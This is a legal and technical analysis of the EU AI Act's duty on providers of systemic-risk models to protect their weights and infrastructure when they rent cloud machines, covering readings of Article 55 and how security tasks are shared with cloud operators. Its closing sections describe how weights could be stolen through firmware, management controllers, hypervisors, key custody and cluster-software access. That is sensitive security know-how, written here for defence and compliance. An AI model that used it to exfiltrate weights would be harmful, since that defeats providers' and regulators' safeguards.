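# Protecting AI training and serving infrastructure that the model provider does not own, under the EU AI Act

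## The legal duty and who owns the machines

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications, but one chapter concerns the large models that many such products run on. Companies that develop the most capable of these models must protect them against theft and leakage, and must also protect the models' physical infrastructure. This duty applies even though several of these companies own very little infrastructure and rent it from Amazon, Google, Oracle, SpaceX and others, mostly in the United States.

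A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The Act's strictest model rules apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models), which are so capable that their failure or misuse could harm public health, safety, security or fundamental rights on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, meaning individual additions and multiplications. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples. An Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts use for comparison, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 10,000 of them reach the threshold in about a month. The research group Epoch AI estimates that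 the largest data centre now running has the computing power of nearly 1.5 million H100s. If the whole site could work on one model at that efficiency, it would reach the threshold in under five hours.

The Act defines the model provider as the company that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. The legal-text site Springlex reproduces this definition in *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. The definition does not depend on who owns the computers, so Anthropic is the provider of Claude whether Claude runs on Amazon's machines or SpaceX's. The cloud operator is the company that owns or runs the rented machines and buildings. It may be a large company like Amazon, a specialist that rents out graphics chips (GPUs), or a landlord of data-centre space.

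The provider most needs to protect the files that contain the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up most of a model, and there are often hundreds of billions of them. Training sets the weights by running huge amounts of text through the model, measuring how far off its predictions were, adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeating. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips working together. Inference, or serving, means running the finished model to answer requests. It continues for as long as the product is on sale, often at many sites, each of which needs a full set of the weights. Both training and inference require the weights to be in the machines that do the arithmetic, so it matters who controls those machines.

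Nearly all protection for model weights has to work before they are stolen, because a provider cannot revoke a stolen copy the way it can change a stolen password. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with that copy and enough chips can run the model without an account. The provider's filters, usage monitoring and bans operate only on its own service, so they do not affect the copy. The copy retains whatever refusals the provider trained into the weights, but the thief can weaken them with some further training. A court might order a known thief to delete the files, but it could not establish that no other copies exist.

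### What the law requires, and since when

Article 55(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and "the physical infrastructure of the model". The Act does not define "adequate" or "physical infrastructure", and the provision contains nothing about who owns the infrastructure.

The preamble gives somewhat more detail. Its recitals help courts interpret the articles but create no duties of their own. *Recital 115*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, extends the protection to "the model and its physical infrastructure, if appropriate, along the entire model lifecycle". The dangers it lists are accidental leakage, unauthorised release, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattack, unauthorised access and theft. It also lists what a provider could secure (weights, algorithms, servers and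 data sets) and how, including through "cyber and physical access controls".

A provider that rents machines often does not control the servers or the physical access controls. The phrase "if appropriate" also matters for rented machines because it is ambiguous. It might qualify the infrastructure, so that a provider need only protect it where that makes sense, or it might qualify the stretch of the lifecycle. Article 55 has no such qualifier.

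Independent experts drafted a voluntary code that providers can use to show that they meet the duty, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. In Commitment 6 of its Safety and Security chapter, signatories promise adequate cybersecurity for their models and the physical infrastructure throughout the lifecycle, including development before release, so that the risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft stay acceptable. They set a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers their security should withstand, and adopt measures to meet it. The commitment applies until the provider publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them. It does not cover a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little. As better downloadable models appear, Commitment 6 will stop covering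 more of the older closed models, though Article 55 contains no matching exemption.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*), but it still owes the duty and has to show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. For those that signed, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance under the Code's own objectives. Article 55 reserves the "presumption of conformity" for European harmonised standards, although CSET described the Code as offering it.

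The duty took effect in stages:

- From 2 August 2025, providers of newly released models had to comply. The Commission could not yet enforce the rules, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.
- On 2 August 2026 the enforcement powers began. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.
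- Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027, under the EU AI Act's *Article 111*. All four of CSET's examples are in this older group.

### Four ways to get the machines

Providers get their computing in four main ways, and the arrangements differ in how much another company controls.

A provider can run its own data centre. For example, Epoch AI lists Meta as the owner of the Prometheus site in Ohio and estimates that the site's computing hardware can draw 676 megawatts (MW). A provider that runs its own data centre decides who enters the building, who administers the servers and what software they run. It still depends on suppliers and contractors, but no other company controls its access to the hardware.

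With a leased building or campus, the provider rents space and power from a landlord and installs machines that it owns or leases separately. TeraWulf, a data-centre developer, has a twenty-year lease of this kind for Anthropic, covering roughly 401 MW in Kentucky, with delivery across 2027 and 2028 (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). The landlord typically looks after the site, electricity and cooling. It does not need a login on any server, but its staff may have physical access to the machines.

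When a model provider rents a computing cluster, the rental includes the machines. Anthropic rents SpaceX's Colossus cluster in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 GPUs and more than 300 MW of power, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX owns the chips. In an arrangement like this, the cloud operator usually maintains the hardware and the network, and often the lowest layers of software, while the provider loads and runs its own model.

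The provider gives up the most control in a managed model service, where the cloud operator runs the provider's model and sells access to it, as Amazon does with Anthropic's Claude on its Bedrock service. Amazon's customers send their requests to Amazon. Because the provider has given the operator a working copy of the model, protecting the weights depends partly on the operator's systems and staff.

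One provider may use several of these at once, and companies' labels for them can mislead. Under its Anthropic Direct programme, Anthropic leases computing capacity from partners, who secure the land, power and buildings and continue to manage the sites. In security terms this is a rented arrangement, although *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes it as Anthropic essentially setting up its own data centres.

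The chips can also belong to someone other than the provider or the site's operator. A financing vehicle bought Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors puts the vehicle's debt at about $35 billion, of which the chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. The newsletter Augment Pulse lists the reported locations as New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. A single server in such a deal may involve a financing vehicle, a landlord, a company that manages the site, and Anthropic.

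### Who runs on whose machines

Epoch AI keeps the most systematic public record, built from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. It lists the owner of the chips separately from their users. It does not show which sites train models and which serve them, and one campus can do both. The table lists major known sites for each provider as of late 2026, not every site the provider uses. Sizes in megawatts are the power available to the computing hardware unless the entry is a plan or a lease.

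Baxtel's directory entry *OpenAI Stargate* lists a site under construction in Shackelford County, Texas, where Vantage Data Centers, not OpenAI, owns the building. Mistral works on a much smaller scale. In June 2025 it announced that it would install 18,000 Nvidia chips in Essonne, south of Paris, for its own cloud service.

| Model provider | Site | Owner | Country | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
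| OpenAI | Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | US | 824 MW; about 1.02 million H100 equivalents | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI | Shackelford County, Texas (under construction) | Vantage (building) | US | 2,000 MW planned for the county site | Baxtel; Epoch AI |
| Anthropic | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | US | 1,037 MW; about 818,000 H100 equivalents | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic | Colossus 1, Memphis | SpaceX | US | over 300 MW; over 220,000 GPUs | PitchBook; Epoch AI |
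| Anthropic | Kentucky campus (from 2027) | TeraWulf (landlord) | US | about 401 MW leased | Cape Fear Advisors |
| Google | Papillion, Nebraska, among others | Google | US | about 80,000 H100 equivalents in August 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Meta | Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | US | 676 MW; about 770,000 H100 equivalents | Epoch AI |
| xAI/SpaceX | Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceX | US | 1,246 MW; about 1.48 million H100 equivalents | Epoch AI |
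| Mistral | Essonne | Mistral's own cloud service | France | 18,000 Nvidia chips (2025 plan) | Company announcement |

In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at only 946 MW in early November, behind New Carlisle, and warned that about one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4. The order of the largest sites is therefore uncertain, though their ownership is much less so. By Epoch's current figures, the five largest sites can draw about 4,400 MW in total. Around two-fifths of that is at New Carlisle, where Amazon owns machines for Anthropic, and Abilene, where Oracle owns machines for OpenAI.

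Google, by contrast, designs its own AI chips, the TPUs, and mostly trains and serves its Gemini models on machines it owns, so the company with the legal duty also controls the machines. It has many sites, though none is among Epoch's five largest. Google also rents out machines. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, alongside $110.0 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. SpaceX likewise uses Colossus 2 for its own models and rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

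These operators have signed the Code as developers of their own models. In SpaceX's case, its xAI business signed the security chapter. Commitment 6 covers a signatory's own models, so Amazon's signature does not extend to Claude on Amazon's machines. Oracle is not on the list of signatories.

Anthropic is the clearest example of a provider that rents, partly because its plan to sell shares required it to publish the figures. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026). Its capacity is on course to grow from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 5 in 2026 and more than 15 in 2028 (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). Musk, whose company would be the seller, has said that Anthropic could seek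 another 10 gigawatts from SpaceX (International Business Times UK, *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*, 2026). For comparison, all 99 sites that Epoch tracks total 15.7 gigawatts.

Anthropic rents computing infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also its investors, customers and competitors. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that these companies may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs. The warning is about commercial information and does not mention model weights. But a provider with that concern has at least as much reason to ask what the companies could learn from the machines it rents.

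Providers also leave rented clusters. Either side can end the SpaceX agreements with 90 days' notice, given no earlier than January 2027 (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). Commitment 6 continues until the weights are public or securely deleted, so a provider that leaves has to make sure that no copy remains on hardware that someone else owns and the next tenant may soon use.

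## What counts as the model's physical infrastructure, and who must protect it

The Act does not define "the physical infrastructure of the model". The phrase might cover only a provider's own server room, or it might also cover a rented rack in another company's building and the substation outside. Christoph Winter, general editor of the first scholarly commentary on the Act's rules for these models, says many of the most consequential rules "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation" (Institute for Law & AI, *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, 2026). Only the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can settle the meaning authoritatively.

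There are three main candidates:

- On the ownership reading, the phrase covers the buildings and machines that the provider owns.
- On the control reading, it covers whatever the provider controls, in the sense of deciding who may enter or what software the machines run. A rented machine can qualify.
- On the location reading, it covers every place that stores or processes the weights, whoever owns or controls it.

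The choice of interpretation matters most for a company like Anthropic, which would have very little infrastructure to protect if only owned infrastructure counted. Google, which trains its models on its own machines, would still have a great deal.

### How the readings fit the text

The wording counts against limiting the duty to infrastructure the provider owns. Article 55 refers to the infrastructure "of the model", not "of the provider", and "of" cannot mean ownership here because a model cannot own property. In recital 115, as the AI Act Service Desk reproduces it, "providers" should protect "the model and its physical infrastructure". Since "providers" is plural, the singular "its" must refer to the model.

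The Code of Practice is worded more loosely. Its signatories promise protection for "their models and their physical infrastructure", where the second "their" could refer to the companies or to the models. *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, a trade-press summary from ASIS International, rewords this as "their physical infrastructure and models", which most readers would take to mean the companies' own sites. But a voluntary code cannot narrow the Act, and the Code's detailed measures do not depend on who owns the site. Samwald and colleagues require a secure registry of all devices and locations that store the weights, and restrictions on who may physically enter data centres.

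The control reading is more attractive because it does not require providers to do the impossible. A footnote to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also gives it some support by treating control over the weights as an important factor in deciding which company has modified a model. But that is a different question from who must protect infrastructure, and the footnote concerns control over weights rather than buildings. The larger problem with this reading is that a provider could reduce its duty by giving control away, and the law would then leave the copies held by other companies unprotected.

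The location reading fits the words best. It also fits the provision's purpose, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal commentary, takes to be stopping unauthorised people from obtaining the weights. Comparing Article 55 with recital 76 supports the same reading. Recital 76 has providers of high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software, take security measures "taking into account as appropriate the underlying ICT infrastructure". Those providers consider the infrastructure when securing the system, whereas Article 55 requires the provider to secure both the model and its physical infrastructure.

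Taken literally, however, the location reading is too narrow because it excludes a server that stores only encryption keys, even though someone who breaks into that server may be able to read the weights. Recital 115 also lists algorithms and data sets among the things a provider could secure, and these may be on other machines. A workable version would cover the machines that hold the weights and any system that gives access to them. It is less clear whether it would also cover machines that hold only training data.

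The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, which builds the model's general capabilities, and not with the smaller experiments before it. The lifecycle includes whatever the provider later does to the model or has others do on its behalf. The Commission interprets "model" broadly because developers constantly produce variants, for example by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. A rented training cluster would therefore count as the model's physical infrastructure from the first day of the pre-training run, and a compressed copy at a serving site would count as the model just as the original does.

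The Commission's view that duties apply while a model is still in training is probably right for models that reach the market. The Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can happen before training ends. That requirement would make little sense if the company had no duties until launch, and recital 115 refers to the "entire model lifecycle". However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before release, and a company becomes a provider only by placing a model on the market. These provisions could mean that nobody has duties for a model still in training. They make the Commission's view harder to defend for a model that the company abandons in training and never sells or uses.

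### Hard cases

The table shows where each reading leads. In every row except the last two, another company owns the machines.

| Case | Ownership reading | Control reading | Location reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus for a single tenant | Not covered | Partly covered | Covered |
| Shared cloud region with one of many copies | Not covered | Little beyond the provider's own software | The machines with the copy, and systems that give access to them |
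| Managed model service | Not covered | Mostly not covered | Covered |
| Copy on a customer's premises | Not covered | Mostly not covered | Covered |
| Power and cooling plant | Covered if the provider owns it | Covered if the provider runs it | Covered only as a route to the weights |
| Openly downloadable model | The provider's own machines | The provider's own machines | Every computer with a copy, unless the duty ends |

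The New Carlisle campus, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, is an example of the first case. Under the ownership reading, the duty would cover the site if Anthropic bought it, even though the sale would not change what a thief could gain there. Under the control reading, the answer depends on details that outsiders cannot see, such as who administers the servers and who has the final say over visitors. The location reading is simple to apply because the campus has a single tenant, so nearly everything in the server halls serves one provider's models. Under this reading, an empty hall on the campus would not count until it held model weights.

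A shared cloud region is a group of data centres that an operator runs as a unit for many customers. Suppose such a region holds one of a model's twenty copies worldwide. The location reading covers the servers with that copy and the operator's systems that can open them, but not the rest of the region. The other nineteen copies do not make this one less important, because a thief needs only one. If each site had a 1 per cent chance of having its copy stolen in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 per cent. Shared regions also make the Code's registry harder to keep. The operator's software may move a customer's work between servers, and the customer may not know which physical machine it is using. The registry has to list devices as well as locations, so the region's name alone would probably not be enough.

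The control reading gives its worst result for a managed model service, such as Claude on Amazon's Bedrock, because the provider's duty would shrink just where it depends most on another company. The Commission's examples weigh against this reading. The Commission counts making a model available through a cloud computing service as placing it on the market, and it treats a developer that uploads a model to another company's online repository as the provider. Neither example describes a managed service exactly, but both are hard to reconcile with the idea that handing a copy to a host ends the developer's responsibility.

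A provider can also install a copy of the model on a customer's own machines, for instance in a bank that does not want its data to leave the building. The European Commission lists this as a way of placing a model on the market. The bank may have duties if it uses the model in a high-risk system, but as *Regulating AI Agents* points out, the Act does not require such users to protect the underlying model from theft. If the provider's duty did not cover the copy on the bank's machines, nobody would have a duty under the AI Act to guard it. This does not prove the location reading, because legislators sometimes leave gaps, but it makes the alternatives less attractive. Although the provider cannot decide who enters the bank's server room, it can decide whether to sell the bank a copy and in what form.

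The power and cooling plant is physical infrastructure, and a data centre stops without it, but it holds no weights. Most of the dangers in recital 115, such as leakage, unauthorised release and theft, concern someone obtaining or misusing the model, and the Code's security commitment has the same focus. Someone who disables the chillers interrupts the service but does not obtain the model. The recital also lists "cyberattacks", which could be read to cover deliberate shutdowns, but that reading would bring local grid equipment into a law about AI models, and little in the text suggests that anyone intended this. The plant matters more as a route to the weights, because a cooling system may share a network with the servers and the technicians who maintain it may walk past the racks. On the location reading, the provider would have to ensure that those routes are closed, but would not have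 to guarantee the power supply.

### Downloadable models and the end of the duty

If anyone may download a model, the location reading, taken literally, would make its provider responsible for every laptop with a copy. No rule in the Act prevents this. Its exemptions for open-source models cover documentation and the appointment of an EU representative, and the European Commission confirms that they do not apply to systemic-risk models. So the provider of a downloadable systemic-risk model must still provide an "adequate" level of protection. Once the weights are public, there is no secret left to protect, so adequate protection against theft is plausibly none. The provider should still protect the official download, because an attacker might replace it with a tampered version.

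The Code's security commitment ends when the weights become "publicly available for download" or the provider securely deletes them. Selling a copy to one bank does not make the weights publicly available, so the commitment continues. It also continues if the provider takes the model off the market but keeps the weights in an archive. The Code's glossary does not define secure deletion, but since the registry has to account for all copies, the provider presumably has to delete all of them to end the commitment, including those that cloud operators and customers hold.

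The Code does not specify who has to make the weights public. On a literal reading, the commitment therefore ends if the provider fails to meet it and a thief posts the weights online for anyone to download. The provider would still answer for the earlier failure, and Article 55 would continue to apply. In practice, there would be little left to secure.

The Code exempts a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of a downloadable one, but whether a model qualifies depends on how the provider compares them. One model can be better at writing software and worse at biology, and the Code has no rule for weighing one capability against the other. A provider that relied on a general test score could exempt a model that is unusually good at a dangerous task.

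For this comparison, the Code's glossary treats each version of a model separately. A provider's small version may therefore be exempt while the full version is not, even when both run in the same building. Every model starts training as a set of nearly random numbers, so an early version is weaker than many downloadable models, and a literal reading would exempt it until it overtakes the best of them. The Code also allows providers to stage their security measures as a model's capabilities grow. Doing this on rented machines to save money would be risky, because an intruder who plants a device in a cluster during the exempt weeks can still have it there when the model becomes worth stealing.

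### Whether renting reduces the duty

On the location reading, a rented machine that holds the weights is part of the model's infrastructure. It does not follow automatically that the tenant, and only the tenant, must answer for it. The argument that it must has four steps:

1. Article 55 places the duty on "providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and names nobody else.
2. A company that rents its machines is still the provider, since the definition depends only on who develops and markets the model.
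3. Nothing in the Act allows a provider to transfer the duty to a supplier.
4. A contract can therefore give the cloud operator tasks, but the duty stays where it was. If the operator performs so badly that protection falls below an adequate level, the provider is in breach.

The first two steps follow from the text of the EU AI Act. The European Commission applies the same logic to development, so if company A has company B develop a model and then places that model on the market, A is the provider. The Commission also says that a developer keeps the duties for its model when it supplies the model in the EU to another company that builds it into a product. The Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, regardless of which country the machines are in.

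The third step relies on the Act's silence, so it matters whether that silence is deliberate. For high-risk systems, Article 25 moves duties between companies. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) cites its rule that anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes a provider and takes on a provider's obligations. Another paragraph of the article requires suppliers of components and services for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the help they will give the provider, and *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) discusses the voluntary model terms that the AI Office may recommend for these agreements. The rules for general-purpose models contain nothing similar for the companies that supply the machines. EU data protection law places a duty of security on both the company that decides how to use personal data and the contractor that processes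 them, so EU legislators evidently know how to divide such a duty when they want to.

The Act's drafters may also have overlooked the issue. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from a Brussels think tank, describes the cloud and model platforms that host many models as intermediaries that the Act "barely contemplates". An oversight would be a good reason to amend the Act, but it would not give cloud operators a duty in the meantime. Separate EU cybersecurity law binds many of them, but it protects their services generally and does not single out model weights.

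In the fourth step, the provider has to "ensure an adequate level" of protection, which is less than a guarantee that no theft will occur. A theft therefore does not by itself prove that the provider breached its duty. Suppose an operator's technician throws away storage drives without wiping them. If the drives held readable weights, the protection was inadequate and the provider has failed in its duty, even if no one steals them. If the provider had encrypted the weights and kept the keys elsewhere, its protection might still be adequate despite the technician's mistake.

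Providers have two main objections to the argument. One is that the wording is flexible, since the Act asks for "adequate" protection and recital 115 adds "if appropriate" and "appropriate to the relevant circumstances". They argue that renting the infrastructure is one of those circumstances, so it should be enough for a provider that rents to choose a reputable operator, configure its own software properly and leave physical security to the operator.

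This is partly right, because a provider does not have to guard Amazon's data centres itself, and the best means of protection will differ between a rented cluster and a building the provider owns. But the recital ties appropriateness to "the risks involved" as well as to the circumstances, and a stolen copy of the model poses the same risk whoever owned the hardware. Samwald and colleagues sensibly let a signatory depart from a listed measure because of its "digital infrastructure", provided it adopts another measure that achieves the same objective and justifies the choice in its report to the AI Office. A provider that falls short of the article also cannot rely on the recital as an excuse, because the Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that the preamble of an EU law is no ground for departing from its actual provisions.

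The other objection is that nobody can fairly be bound to control a building that belongs to someone else, and the provider has no right to dismiss the operator's staff or rewire its doors. The usual reply is that the provider chose the building. It can compare operators before it signs, insist on conditions, keep its strongest models elsewhere, or refuse to put weights on the site. The duty is therefore not impossible to meet, because the provider can always keep the weights out of places it cannot make adequately safe.

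That reply is convincing for a new contract but weaker for an old one. Few sites can support training the largest models, and a provider with a twenty-year lease cannot easily move if the landlord's standards slip or another company buys the site. On a rented cluster, the provider can at least delete its own weights quickly, though it will still owe rent on the idle chips. In a managed service, the operator holds the working copy, so even deletion requires its cooperation. The objection is strongest there, but it is mainly a reason for the provider to secure its rights before it hands over the copy, and it does not justify a lower standard afterwards.

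Under the AI Act as it stands, a cloud operator owes the duty in Article 55 only if it is itself the provider of a model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues for new legal obligations on companies that supply computing power, including one to safeguard AI systems as "securers". One advantage of this proposal is that the company that runs a building can usually secure it more cheaply than its tenant can.

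### When a cloud operator becomes a provider

A cloud operator can become the provider of a model that began elsewhere, as well as of those it develops itself.

The simplest way for an operator to become a model's provider is by paying a laboratory to develop the model and then marketing it under its own name. The laboratory is not the provider in that case.

It is less clear whether a company becomes the provider of an existing model by putting its own name on it. For high-risk systems, Article 25 makes a company a provider if it puts its name on a system already on the market. The chapter on general-purpose models has no such rule, and "placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time. If the original developer has already done that, an operator that resells the model under a new name does not seem to meet the definition. The Commission's examples do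 not cover the case. The gap matters little in practice so long as the original developer remains the provider, because it is then still responsible for the weights.

An operator can also become the model's provider when the developer excludes the EU market. Suppose an American laboratory licenses its model to an operator and excludes, in a "clear and unequivocal way", any distribution or use in the EU. If the operator builds the model into an assistant and sells that assistant in the EU anyway, the European Commission treats the operator as the provider of the model. Without such an exclusion, the laboratory is the provider, even if it never sold anything in Europe itself, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* also explains.

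A company that modifies someone else's model can also become the provider of the modified version, but only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies modifying a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

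The threshold is very high for a large model. If a model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, an operator would have to use more than 10^26 operations to modify it before becoming a provider. That much computation would occupy 10,000 H100 chips for over nine months. A company that can neither know nor estimate the original figure has to use a fallback threshold of a third of 10^25 operations. This is about thirty times lower in this example, and the same chips would reach it in about ten days. An operator that hosted the original training run would rarely qualify for the fallback, since it could estimate the figure from its own records of chips and hours.

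The changes that operators routinely make to a hosted model, such as compressing it or adapting it to their own chips, are far below either threshold. If the operator makes them on the provider's behalf, they count as the provider's own development anyway. When an operator fine-tunes a model for a customer, it is less clear who modified it. In a managed service, the customer may supply examples through an online interface while the operator's machines adjust a copy of the weights that the customer never holds. The Commission would decide case by case who made the modification, and control over the weights is an important factor. The operator could therefore count as the modifier, but this matters only if the fine-tuning is large enough to reach a threshold.

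An operator that crosses the threshold by modifying a systemic-risk model becomes the provider of another systemic-risk model. It must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55, including the security duty. A recital limits a modifier's obligations to the modification. The operator can follow this limit in its documentation by covering just the new training data, but the limit is a poor fit for security. The modified weights contain most of what the original training produced, so the operator cannot protect its own contribution separately.

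Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a law firm's commentary, notes that both the original provider and the company that modified the model may then have to comply. If the operator keeps the original and modified versions on the same servers, each company has a duty to protect its own model, and a single intruder could put both companies in breach.

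## How security tasks are divided between model provider and cloud operator

A model provider that is accountable for machines it does not run needs to know which security tasks the operator performs and which are left to the provider. Cloud companies publish this division under the name "shared responsibility".

The *Shared Responsibility Model* of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, divides security tasks by layer. AWS secures everything from the building up to the host operating system, which runs the physical server. The customer secures the guest operating system, which runs inside the share of the server the customer rents, and everything installed on top of it. The division depends on the product. For the storage service S3, AWS also runs the operating system and the storage software, while the customer decides who has access and how to encrypt the data.

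Microsoft and Google Cloud divide security tasks with their customers in much the same way. Both distinguish rented infrastructure, platforms on which customers build, and finished software, and the operator does more of the security work at each step. On rented infrastructure, Google leaves "the bulk of the security responsibilities" to the customer.

Microsoft, Google Cloud and AWS each describe how security responsibilities are divided for AI. Microsoft distinguishes three layers, which are the platform that runs a model, the applications built on it and the way people use those applications. It places the weights in the platform layer and generally holds whoever performs a task responsible for it. If a company brings its own model to rented Azure machines, Microsoft supplies the infrastructure and the company manages the model's security. Google Cloud secures its data centres and its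 AI platform, while customers control access, move to updated software images and comply with the laws that apply to them. AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts customers into five scopes by how much of a model they own. A company that trains a model from scratch is in Scope 5, where "You own every aspect of the model".

These schemes are written for the operator's customers, so they fit a managed model service badly. Anthropic is AWS's customer when it trains Claude on Amazon's machines. But when AWS sells access to Claude through Bedrock, the customer is the company that builds a chatbot with it, and AWS puts that company in Scope 3. Anthropic is then AWS's supplier, and the matrix has no scope for suppliers. All models on Bedrock run inside AWS's infrastructure, according to AWS's *Security* page for its application builder, so the protection of Claude's weights there depends on whatever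 the two companies have agreed privately.

### Doing a task and answering for it

Shared responsibility describes who does a task, but does not settle who is liable to the regulator if the task is not done. Under AWS's scheme, for example, the operator is responsible for fixing its virtualisation software. If it leaves a known vulnerability there for three months, the model provider may have a claim under its contract, but would still have to answer to the AI Office.

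In cloud security, a customer "inherits" a control, such as locks or guards, when the operator performs it for all customers. Google Cloud tells customers that they can show inherited controls to auditors and regulators as evidence. For payment-card security, it also publishes a matrix that divides the requirements between itself and the customer. A model provider could use the same kind of evidence to argue that its protection is adequate.

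Google also promotes an alternative that it calls "shared fate", because it thinks shared responsibility doesn't do enough to give customers good security. Under this approach, Google supplies secure default configurations and tested templates, which may prevent mistakes. It also works with two insurers on cover for cyber losses, which may pay for some of the consequences when mistakes happen.

Customers often wrongly assume that the operator handles tasks that are their own, according to the US Department of Defense. ITPro's *Shared fate vs shared responsibility* reports the related criticism that the scheme's boundaries are too rigid and can leave gaps. Model providers are unusually skilled customers and may misjudge which tasks are theirs less often than most. They are more at risk of a different mistake, treating a task as finished once it belongs to the operator.

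### The layers, from the building up

The layers of a computer system are stacked, and whoever controls one layer can usually read or alter the layers above it. A model provider can therefore complete all of its own security tasks and still lose the weights through a lower layer. Diagrams of shared responsibility often obscure this risk because they show the two companies' areas side by side.

The lowest layer is the building, with its power supply and guards. If the provider leases a campus, it can add its own cages, locks and cameras to the landlord's. If it rents a cluster, the operator decides who enters the building, and the provider learns what the operator chooses or has agreed to report. The operator may itself be a tenant, and the guards then work for a landlord the provider has never dealt with.

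The next layer is the hardware and its firmware, the built-in software that starts a component before any operating system loads. The owner of the machines normally chooses, repairs and updates both. A tenant can often read the firmware's version number, but a tampered-with component could report a false one. This layer also includes the cables and switches that connect the chips. In the usual arrangement, as *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes it, the provider controls its rented software environment but not the connections, the neighbouring machines or the physical chips.

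Most servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer on the main circuit board. Technicians use it to remotely restart the server, view its screen, replace its firmware or load a different operating system, even when the server has crashed or is switched off. On a rented cluster, the operator usually keeps this access to itself. Because the controller works independently of the main operating system, the provider's own logs may record little or nothing of what someone does through it. The controllers typically share a separate management network, which Jain and colleagues list as one route by which another machine in the data centre might reach a server that holds a model.

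The hypervisor is software that splits one physical machine among several tenants. It assigns memory to each tenant's virtual machine and can read that memory unless the hardware prevents it. AWS controls this layer. A model provider can avoid the hypervisor by renting "bare metal", which means whole servers on which it installs its own operating system. This removes the other tenants from the machine, along with the most convenient place for an operator to copy the weights. The firmware and the management controller remain, and the provider depends on the operator to have cleaned both after the previous tenant.

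The protection of stored weights depends largely on who holds the encryption keys. The operator can hold them, the model provider can control them inside the operator's key service, or the provider can keep them in its own system. Google Cloud's AI platform offers the second option and a service that shows customers when Google staff access their content, although some of the platform's generative AI features do not support every control. Under the second option, the provider can set permissions and withdraw a key, but the operator's equipment still performs the encryption. If the provider keeps the keys elsewhere, someone who steals a drive cannot read the weights on it. The rented machine still needs the weights in readable form to run the model.

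Cluster software makes thousands of servers usable as one machine. It decides where each job runs, connects jobs to storage and restarts those that fail. An administrator of this software may be able to start another program on a server that already holds the model's weights, or give that program access to the weight files. Model providers often run the software themselves on a rented cluster, but cloud operators also sell it as a service, in which case the operator's administrators have that power.

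The model server is the top layer. It loads the weights into the GPUs and answers requests. On a leased campus or a rented cluster, the provider writes or chooses this program, while in a managed model service the operator runs it. The program needs the weights in readable form, so anyone who can change it unnoticed can get them without attacking the layers below.

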